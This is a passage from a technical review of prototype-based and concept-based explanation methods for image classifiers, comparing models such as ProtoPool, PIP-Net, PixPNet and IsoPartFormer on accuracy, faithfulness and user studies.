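Starting with many prototypes improved accuracy. With ResNet-34, merging 2,000 prototypes down to 400 gave 74.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the beginning and 68.3% for a model that shared 400 prototypes throughout training.

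ProtoPool learns which prototypes classes should share during training, so it needs no merging step. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) give each class up to ten slots, which are filled from a shared pool of 202 prototypes for CUB. Each slot starts as a nearly even probability distribution over the pool. A technique called Gumbel-softmax gradually concentrates the distribution on one prototype while still allowing training by gradients. An extra loss penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same class. In one example, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes of yellow feathers, and each has three prototypes of its own.

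ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting a prototype's average similarity over the image from its maximum. For example, a prototype whose similarity peaks at 6.10 on a wing and averages 0.52 over the image scores 5.58. The score is close to zero for a prototype that matches the whole background equally well, which discourages the model from learning such prototypes.

Unlike ProtoTree, ProtoPool starts training with positive evidence only. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree could label a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which is true of many other species. Nauta and colleagues consider reasoning from absent features natural for humans and an efficient way to use few prototypes. An absent feature can narrow the choice after other tests have ruled out most species, but a path through the tree based mainly on absent features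 gives little information about the bird itself.

### Parts that can move

A bird's head and tail change their relative positions when it turns or takes off. In Deformable ProtoPNet, each prototype is a 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 group of parts. A small layer uses the image's features to predict how far to shift each part from its usual position. The prototype's score is the sum of the parts' similarities at these shifted positions. Projection takes all the parts of a prototype from the same training image, so a person can see them together.

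Donnelly and colleagues also changed the training. They measure similarity by the angle between vectors, and during training they artificially increase the similarity to prototypes of wrong classes. The network then has to separate the classes more clearly to get a low loss.

On full CUB photographs, the version with 2 by 2 prototypes beat the ordinary network with every set of convolutional layers. With ResNet-34, it reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary network and 72.4% for ProtoPNet. But the same model without movable parts also reached 76.8%. With ResNet-50, movement changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It helped more with 3 by 3 prototypes and VGG-16, raising accuracy from 67.9% to 73.8%. Most of the improvement over ProtoPNet therefore comes from the other changes, while movement mainly makes the explanation more flexible. The explanation is also large, with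 2,000 prototypes of four parts each. Donnelly and colleagues still found image parts that the model scored as similar but that did not look similar to people.

### Few prototypes and the option to abstain

Reducing the number of prototypes can make each one harder to understand. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, illustrate this with cartoon pictures that belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog. A model that only needs to predict the class could learn a single prototype that responds to both. The model would be accurate and compact, but the prototype would have no clear meaning.

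PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it is given any class labels. It treats each channel of the last feature map as a prototype and applies softmax across the channels, so the scores at each location add up to 1. During training, the network receives two altered versions of the same photograph and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. If z′ and z″ are the scores for one patch in the two versions, the loss is the average of −log(z′·z″) over all patches. It is zero only if, for every patch, both versions give the same prototype a score of 1. A second loss penalizes prototypes that are missing from a batch of images, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same one.

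The network then learns to score each class as a weighted sum of the prototypes' presence scores. A prototype's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the image. The weights cannot be negative, and training drives more than 99% of them to zero. As *Beyond L₂* points out, the predicted class's exact score can then be calculated from only the prototypes with non-zero weights for that class. For CUB, a version built on ConvNeXt-Tiny uses 495 prototypes. On average, about ten relevant prototypes are present in a photograph, and four of them count towards the predicted species.

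If an image contains no relevant prototypes, every class scores close to zero and PIP-Net can abstain. ProtoPNet's softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes. To test abstention, Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on 37 breeds of cats and dogs and set thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs. These thresholds accepted only 0.9% of car photographs but 12.9% of bird photographs, so abstention works less well for images that are more similar to the training data.

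PIP-Net cannot count parts, because one wheel and four wheels give the same presence score if the best match is equally good. It also loses accuracy on more varied images. On a dataset of 158 ImageNet classes, it reached 85% accuracy with 262 prototypes, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

### Accuracy and prototype counts compared

The table compares single models. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoPShare, ProtoTree and ProtoPool come from the ProtoPool paper, and the others from each model's own paper.

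| Convolutional layers | Model | Prototypes, CUB | Accuracy, CUB | Prototypes, Cars | Accuracy, Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 86.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5% | 195 | 88.9% |
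| ResNet-50 | Deformable ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 86.4% | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | PIP-Net | 731 | 82.0% | 669 | 86.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | PIP-Net | 495 | 84.3% | 515 | 88.2% |

ProtoPool gives the clearest evidence that a model needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet uses. With the same ResNet-34 layers, it is slightly more accurate than ProtoPNet on birds with about an eighth as many prototypes, and clearly more accurate on cars with about a tenth as many.

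Comparisons between different convolutional layers are less reliable. For CUB, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while the ResNet-34 models were pretrained on ImageNet. This difference probably explains much of ProtoPool's jump from 80.3% with ResNet-34 to 85.5% with ResNet-50, because the much deeper ResNet-152 reached only 81.5% with ImageNet pretraining. ProtoTree's apparent advantage over ProtoPNet also shrinks to about one point when both use this kind of pretrained ResNet-50, with ProtoPNet scoring 81.1% in tests by Donnelly and colleagues.

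Ensembles narrow the differences in accuracy further. On CUB, five ProtoTrees reached 87.2%, five ProtoPools 87.6% and five Deformable ProtoPNets 87.8%. The ProtoTree and ProtoPool ensembles each used about 1,000 prototypes in total, and the Deformable ProtoPNet ensemble used about 10,000.

### How many prototypes, and what do they mean?

Elhadri and colleagues, who surveyed work published from 2019 to 2025, found that nobody knows how to choose the best number of prototypes. A small set is quicker to inspect, but a larger one can give distinct features their own prototypes. Sharing and pruning prototypes reduce duplication but don't determine the right number. Redundancy persists in newer models. Zhu, Fan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, describe prototypes as usually focusing on repetitive concepts.

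The meaning of a prototype is harder to establish than its number. As with a BagNet's patches, a picture of a yellow belly doesn't show which of its features matters. *This Looks Like Those* helps a reader narrow this down by showing several patches for each prototype, but according to Elhadri and colleagues, the reader still has to infer what the patches have in common. Another model in the survey, LucidPPN, separates colour from the other features but leaves shape and texture mixed.

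Annotated body parts offer a partial check on whether prototypes are meaningful. For each prototype, Nauta and colleagues took the ten CUB images with the strongest responses and measured how often the matching patches contained the same body part. On test images, the average was 0.93 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.65 for PIP-Net with ResNet-50, 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. PIP-Net's training and the choice of convolutional layers both help. A prototype with a low score can still be meaningful, because one that responds to anything bright blue would be easy to understand even if the blue patches were on different body parts. A prototype can also match the same part every time without making clear which property of that part matters. *Personalized Interpretability*, which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users frequently encounter prototypes without a clear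 concept.

Elhadri and colleagues also report that training the same model again can produce different prototypes, so a network that compares beaks may not do so after retraining.

Some prototypes are easy to understand but irrelevant to the task. A PIP-Net trained to classify skin lesions learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A person who spots such a prototype can remove it, and ProtoPDebug adds a loss that discourages the network from learning it again. But such feedback can lower accuracy if people reject useful features because they look unfamiliar.

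## Does a prototype respond to the part it shows?

ProtoPNet calculates its class scores from its prototype similarities, so it certainly uses its prototypes. Its explanation also shows a box around a patch of the new photograph and another around a patch of a training photograph. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the pixels in the first box produced the similarity, or that the network matched the two patches because of something a person would also notice, though a reader will naturally assume both.

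### Why the box can mislead

ProtoPNet draws the box on an enlarged map of similarities, as if each location of the feature map described only the part of the photograph at the same position. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that this ignores the structure of the network. If an extra layer swapped the rows and columns of the feature map, the boxes would move to the wrong places. ProtoPNet's predictions would stay the same, because it keeps only the highest similarity, wherever it occurs.

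Ordinary convolutional networks roughly preserve positions, so wide receptive fields are the bigger problem in practice. In most published models of this type, every location of the feature map can depend on every pixel. The narrowest receptive field that Carmichael and colleagues found, in a VGG-19, covered about 70% of the photograph on average. A box around a bird's head may therefore contain only a small share of the pixels that influenced the score. Luo and colleagues found that pixels near the centre of a receptive field have the most influence, so the box could still be roughly right, but checking this requires an experiment.

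A separate problem is that patches with nearby feature vectors need not look alike, because training arranges the vectors to separate the species. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a reader of ProtoPNet's explanations has to assume the network rates two patches as similar if and only if a person would. They tested both directions of this assumption on CUB, with ProtoPNets built on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19.

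### Crafted noise and compressed images

In the first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with a photograph of a bird in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it at the belly. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. After 40 steps, the network matched the head prototype to the belly, in one example with a higher score than the head had received. The researchers used only photographs that the network classified correctly before and after the change, so nobody could tell from the label that the explanation no longer made sense.

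This result disproves the assumption that patches with high similarity always look alike. It doesn't show how often the assumption fails on ordinary photographs, because such precisely crafted noise is unlikely to occur by chance. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising", since researchers already knew that crafted noise can mislead neural networks.

Their second experiment used image compression instead of an attack. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved those species' training images as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint traces of compression. After training, they took compressed test images of these species, recorded the score of the best-matching prototype, and replaced each image with its uncompressed original. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell.

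The network had evidently learned to use the compression traces to help identify the species. Yet its explanations showed one bird part next to another, with no sign that compression mattered. The same could happen whenever images of different classes come from different sources. People can easily spot a strange match between bird parts, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that errors are harder to notice in medical images. Data augmentation and training on images with crafted noise made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

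### Changing the image outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, directly tested whether a prototype's similarity to an image depends only on the pixels inside its box. For each CUB test image, they found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of values in its enlarged similarity map. They then searched for pixel changes outside the box that would reduce the similarity as much as possible. Such changes would have no effect if only the pixels inside the box mattered.

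The table shows the relative drop in similarity, how far the box moved, and each model's accuracy before and after the changes. The shift is 0% if the old and new boxes coincide and 100% if they do not overlap. TesNet is a relative of ProtoPNet that measures similarity by projecting feature vectors onto the prototypes instead of using distances. "Retrained" models had extra training designed to reduce the problem.

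| Model | Drop in similarity | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
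| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, retrained | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its similarity even though nothing inside the box had changed. On average, 13.5 more prototypes of other species then outscored it. These are worst-case figures, because the search looked for the most damaging changes. So pixels outside the box can matter, but an ordinary change of background might have a much smaller effect.

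The retraining has two components. One passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. The other hides random rectangles in half of the training images. The second pass makes training about 40% longer, while the rectangles add almost no time. For ProtoPNet on CUB, the rectangles alone cut the drop in similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. On Stanford Cars, they had almost no effect alone, but together with the penalty they cut the drop from 28.4% to 1.3%, with accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

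The repair usually reduces accuracy little or not at all, though a strong penalty lowered ProtoTree's accuracy from 82.5% to 72.4%. ProtoPool barely improved. The similarity measure also seems important, because TesNet remained robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special loss terms. They suspect its use of projection explains most of its advantage.

### Does a prototype stay on the same body part?

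A prototype that represents a head should match heads in other photographs of the species. Huang, Xue and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They placed a 72-by-72-pixel box around each prototype's best match and used CUB's keypoints to record which body parts fell inside. A prototype is consistent if the same part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test images of its species. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the average percentage of images in which adding random noise leaves exactly the same parts in the box.

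| Model with ResNet-34 | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

About 85% of this ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. With four other sets of convolutional layers, ProtoPNet's consistency score ranged from 21.2 to 31.6. A ProtoTree with a better pretrained network reached 82.2% accuracy but a consistency score of 16.4, so a low score can have causes other than a weak classifier.

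*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of prototypes that match parts other than the one they show. A prototype from the neck of a rusty blackbird matched eyes, beaks and necks in the closest test images. In a network trained on everyday objects, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and the whole vehicle. For a photograph of a western grebe cropped to the head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species.

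Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to competition between species with nearly identical parts, such as the wings of the chipping sparrow and the field sparrow. Their model therefore counts each prototype only towards its own class. They also train late layers to preserve the spatial layout of early layers, which have smaller receptive fields. The first change raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5, and the second raised it to 70.6. Accuracy also rose, from 82.3% to 84.0%.

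The improvement has a less obvious drawback. According to Carmichael and colleagues, this model omits the projection step, so the training patch that illustrates a prototype is only the nearest example and may differ from the prototype itself.

Consistency also doesn't fully test whether a prototype depends on the part inside its box. The score measures only where the peak falls, so a prototype could always peak on the head and still depend on the branch and the sky. The 72-pixel box is also the same size for every network, whatever its receptive field.

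### Restricting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues propose PixPNet, which limits how much of the image each location can depend on. They calculate the exact receptive field of every location and cut the network off at an earlier layer, before the fields grow too large. The box then shows the full region that could have influenced a score. For a heatmap, PixPNet gives each pixel the highest similarity of any location whose receptive field includes it. Each class score is the sum of that class's ten similarities, which shortens a full explanation from 4,000 numbers to ten.

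Carmichael and colleagues compared several versions on full CUB photographs. The receptive field is the average percentage of the photograph that can influence one location.

| Network | Receptive field | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 47.6 | 64.2 |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 69.5 | 51.6 |
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 66.9 | 45.0 |

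Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points lower when the receptive field was reduced to about a tenth of the photograph, but the networks also differ in design and depth, so the receptive field may not account for the whole difference. The version with the smallest receptive field is still about as accurate as the best single ProtoPNet on full photographs in Donnelly and colleagues' tests (75.4%). Stability is lower with smaller receptive fields, so a precisely localised match may not withstand noise.

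Published accuracies for the older models may also be slightly too high. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's original code used accuracy on the test images to guide training, and that the published code of later models based on it had no separate validation set either. PixPNet uses one, which puts it at a disadvantage in comparisons.

To check their heatmaps, they started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels, beginning with those the heatmap marked as most important. If the heatmap is good, the prototype's similarity score should recover after only a few pixels are restored. For the VGG-13 version, their method needed 13.0% of the pixels, while ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity map needed 84.1%. For a ResNet-50 with a receptive field of about 70% of the image, the figures were 72.8% and 97.8%. Improving the heatmap thus helps much less if the network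 combines information from most of the image.

As with BagNets, the patch doesn't show which of its properties mattered. A PixPNet could still learn to use compression traces, for example, because they occur inside small patches.

### Isolating the parts in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, every image patch exchanges information with every other patch through attention. After a few layers, the vector for a patch on the head can contain information about the tail. Cutting the network off early is therefore less useful than in a convolutional network, where receptive fields grow gradually.

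In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much part-based transformers depend on this exchange. They processed each region used in an explanation separately, with all other patches removed, and recorded the accuracy of the unchanged model. Then they retrained its last layers under the same restriction. The results below are for CUB.

| Model | Normal | Isolated regions | Isolated, after retraining |
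|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

The drop in the middle column could mean that the models need information from outside the regions, or that they fail on isolated patches because they were not trained on any. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so its regions contain enough evidence to identify most birds. The original PDiscoFormer could still have relied on other parts of the image.

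In a second test, Tomczyk and colleagues altered the pixels. When they replaced a region with its average colour, the transformer version of ProtoPNet still assigned it 84% of its original evidence. The evidence assigned to a region changed by 49% when they removed all the others. These results strongly suggest that the scores depend heavily on the rest of the image, although altered images have the same drawback here as in LIME.

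Their own model, IsoPartFormer, treats a bird as a graph of up to six parts, which it learns to find without annotations. It processes each part separately and compares the result with a learned prototype for that part of each species. Birds can also differ in how their parts combine, so the model processes every pair of parts together and compares each pair with a prototype of its own. The class score is the exact sum of the terms for the parts and the pairs:

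score = (sum over up to 6 parts) + (sum over up to 15 pairs)

A head term can't use information from the tail. Any evidence that requires both parts appears in the head–tail term, where a reader can see it.

Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same model with unrestricted attention. On CUB, the largest version's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.9%. IsoPartFormer's explanations predicted the effects of changes to the image much better than the other models' explanations did. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed individual parts, the rank correlation between the effects and the contributions the explanation had assigned to those parts was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other models.

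IsoPartFormer uses features computed from the whole image to select the patches that belong to the bird's head, and it weights each part by its share of the bird's area. A part's outline and weight can therefore depend on the rest of the photograph, even though the description of its contents does not.

### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction?

Even if every box were correct, an explanation could leave out scores that the prediction depends on. ProtoPNet usually displays only about ten of its 2,000 prototypes for CUB. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many scores a reader needs to know before the label is certain. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about a network's internal features such that every image for which they hold must receive the same label.

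They illustrate the idea with a network that has five prototypes and distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The class scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation that gave only the strongest match would be "royal penguin, because of the royal's beak". But another image could have the same score of 8 for the royal's beak, along with 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for its neck patch. The emperor score would then be 137 and the royal score still 115, so the label would be emperor even though the strongest match was still the royal's beak.

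The simplest way to find a sufficient set is to add prototypes in order of similarity, highest first. At each step, the similarity of every prototype outside the set must lie between 0 and the lowest value in the set. The algorithm assigns these prototypes the values that most favour the competing class and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. If only the royal's beak is known, the other four similarities could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and in the worst case the emperor scores 216 and the royal 120. Adding the emperor's neck patch, with its similarity of 3, limits the remaining three to at most 3. The worst case is then 95 for the royal and 81 for the emperor, which guarantees the label. The sufficient explanation includes a prototype that counts against the prediction, because the reader has to know that this evidence was weak.

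Two other methods use the geometry of the feature space. The first uses the triangle inequality. If a location is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the location is between 4 and 6 from the other prototype. A few known distances can thus limit many unknown ones. The second method treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype and encloses the intersection of these spheres in a smaller sphere. Both methods add pairs of locations and prototypes until the label is certain, then remove every unnecessary pair.

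For real networks, the sufficient sets are large. On CUB, a ProtoPNet needed an average of 217 prototypes to guarantee a prediction when it was correct and 352 when it was incorrect. On Stanford Cars, it needed 12 and 141. With the triangle inequality, correct CUB predictions required an average of 671 pairs, and incorrect ones required all 98,000 (49 locations times 2,000 prototypes). Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of the set could help flag uncertain predictions.

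*Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other designs. The table gives the number of prototypes needed on CUB when the algorithm adds them in order of similarity.

| Model | Average number | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 218 | 83.9% |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 44 | 82.5% |
| TesNet | 58 | 156 | 86.8% |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 38 | 82.7% |

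PIP-Net's sets are small partly because its weights are sparse and non-negative. Its similarities also cannot exceed 1, which limits how much an unlisted prototype can help another class. Even so, PIP-Net needed more than 100 prototypes on a dataset of flowers.

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations they examined are misleading, meaning that the displayed scores fit more than one label. This standard is strict because the algorithm considers every combination of similarities within its limits, including some that real photographs may never produce. A shorter list of scores might therefore be enough in practice. The guarantee also covers only the scores, so if a head prototype responds to the sky, a formally sufficient explanation will include its exact similarity and still mislead the reader about the bird.

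### What people make of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust predictions, even incorrect ones, and were not distinct enough for participants to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A convincing match between two patches may therefore give users unjustified confidence.

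HIVE also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise these ratings in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* because people interpret fine-grained scales differently, which makes their answers hard to compare. HIVE also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, although the network combines these scores to reach its decision. Participants who saw the scores might have found it easier to recognise a doubtful prediction. The concern about patches that people find hard to interpret still remains, however. In a user study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, participants did not find many of the learned prototypes useful.

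Tomczyk and colleagues followed HIVE's approach in a pilot study with 33 people. Participants used an explanation to choose the correct bird species from four candidates and also tried to predict which species the model had chosen.

| Explanation | Chose the correct species | Predicted the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |
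| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |

Random guessing would identify the correct species 25% of the time. IsoPartFormer did best on both tasks, but the study was small, and the researchers report a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer. With IsoPartFormer, participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, but with PDiscoFormer they were more confident in their incorrect answers. Even with isolated parts, participants chose the wrong species more than half the time.

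## Can a trained network be split into parts without changing its predictions?

ProtoPNet and its successors learn their parts while training a new model, so they cannot explain a network that has already been trained. Other methods keep a trained network's weights unchanged and look for recurring parts in its features. The weighted sum at the end of a network like ResNet-50 is easy to split exactly, but it is hard to find a few terms that a person can understand and that still account for most of the total.

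### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduces ACE, a prominent automatic method that explains one class at a time. ACE cuts about 50 images of the class into segments at three levels of detail, enlarges each segment to the network's input size, and records the features it produces in a late layer. The k-means algorithm then groups segments with similar features. ACE discards outliers and treats each remaining group as a concept, such as "police logo". It ranks the concepts by TCAV score, the share of the class's images whose class score rises when their features move slightly in the concept's direction.

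People found the groups coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. ACE also revealed a shortcut in Inception-V3, where players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for predicting the class "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they examined from that class.

ACE segments images without considering what the network responds to, and an enlarged segment on a plain background looks unlike any training photograph. ACE also discards some segments and provides no way to compute the network's output from its concepts, so nobody can calculate how much of a prediction the concepts explain.

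### Factorising the features

ICE replaces the clusters with a factorisation that can be reversed. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, stack the feature vectors from all locations of a class's images into one large table V and approximate it as

V = S·P + U.

Each row of P is a part, S records how strongly each part is present at each location, and U is the remainder. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) searches for the S and P that make U as small as possible, with no negative numbers in either, so parts cannot cancel each other out.

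Suppose a feature map of a Scott's oriole has four locations and three channels. NMF can rebuild it exactly from a "head" part (2, 1, 0) and a "belly" part (0, 1, 2):

| Location | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Strength of "head" | Strength of "belly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Throat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Belly | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
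| Average | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the classification head's weights for this species are v = (3, 0, 3), the logit is 3·1 + 0·1.25 + 3·1.5 = 7.5. Each part's weight is its dot product with v, which is 6 for both parts here. The head part contributes 0.5·6 = 3 and the belly part 0.75·6 = 4.5. In a real network, U is not zero, so the logit includes an extra term for U that doesn't come from any of the parts.

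Zhang, Madumal and colleagues compared three ways to find the parts in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and CUB. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers, reproduced the networks' outputs best, followed closely by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Clustering did worst. With 30 or more parts per class, classifying from features rebuilt from the parts lowered accuracy by 2% to 5% for PCA and NMF. This test used only five candidate classes, which makes the correct label easier to pick.

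The ranking changed when 157 people had to match a highlighted image region to one of five parts. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, they succeeded 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. NMF's lead over clustering was statistically significant in only one of three set-ups, but PCA clearly achieved its fidelity by using parts that people struggled to recognise.

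CRAFT, the method used to explain why a network labelled an astronaut as a shovel, applies NMF to the network's features for random crops of images. Fel and colleagues choose the images by the label the network predicts, so misclassified images are included. When a part is hard to name, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their features in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several patterns into one. To measure importance, CRAFT randomly weakens the parts and calculates each part's total Sobol index, which is the share of the resulting variation in the output that depends on that part, including its interactions with the others.

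Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's labels for new images. They divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations. For telling huskies from wolves, where the network had a bias to discover, the ratio was 1.53 with CRAFT, 1.34 with Grad-CAM and 1.15 with ACE. No method helped with telling apart two species of fox, and participants who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none, with a ratio of 0.87.

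### Measuring what the parts leave out

A high importance score shows that a concept is related to a prediction. But as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out, a method could find several mildly relevant concepts and miss the critical one. ConceptSHAP, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore scores the whole set of concepts for completeness:

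completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

If a network labels 90% of images correctly, predictions from its concept scores alone can reach 80% accuracy, and guessing gives 2%, then the completeness is (80 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.89. ConceptSHAP learns concept directions that raise this score while keeping each direction close to real image patches and different from the other directions. It then divides the score among the concepts using Shapley values, which average how much a concept adds to every possible subset of the others.

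Judging concepts as a set matters when they interact. Yeh, Kim and colleagues imagine a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of features are present, where each feature is present with probability one half. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess the output, so completeness stays at 0 until the last feature is added. In a test on artificial images whose labels were determined by five shapes, participants recognised all five from ConceptSHAP's examples and three from ACE's.

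The score has two weaknesses as a measure of explanation. It compares predictions with the true labels, so it does not directly measure agreement with the network. It also relies on a small neural network with 500 hidden units to turn the concept scores back into features, a step no reader could follow.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) avoids that extra network. It defines a concept as a subspace, meaning all the combinations of several directions, because one direction may be too narrow for a concept that varies in appearance. Its algorithm groups feature vectors that can be built from one another, then uses PCA to find the main directions of each group. Everything outside these subspaces forms a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder, plus the head's constant term, always add up to the logit.

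Completeness then follows from the head's weights. If v⊥ is the part of v that lies outside all the concepts, the score is

η = 1 − |v⊥|² / |v|².

In the oriole example, v = (3, 0, 3) is the sum of the head part, the belly part and a remainder of (1, −2, 1). The squared length is 6 for the remainder and 18 for v, so η is 1 − 6/18, or 0.67. Vielhaben and colleagues stop adding concepts when η reaches 0.5. Their explanation of a police van lists concepts that look like windows and livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. These add up to the logit only when combined with a remainder that mostly covers the background and counts against the class. The exact total therefore does not mean that the named concepts explain the whole prediction.

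MCD's concepts can also be hard to recognise. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, which finds concepts with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. It also uses a masking technique designed for convolutional networks, so that the area around a segment distorts the segment's features less.

A sparse autoencoder, which researchers first used widely on language models, is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each feature vector from only a few of them. All classes share the same list. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt features, which does not directly measure the resulting error in the class scores.

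### Making the parts add up exactly

Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks, from Tan and colleagues, leave no separate remainder. An earlier method, which Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar describe, approximated the head's weights with a few labelled concepts. Tan and colleagues need no labels and rebuild the weights exactly, in three steps for each class:

1. NMF factorises the features of the class's images into k parts p₁, …, pₖ, usually three.
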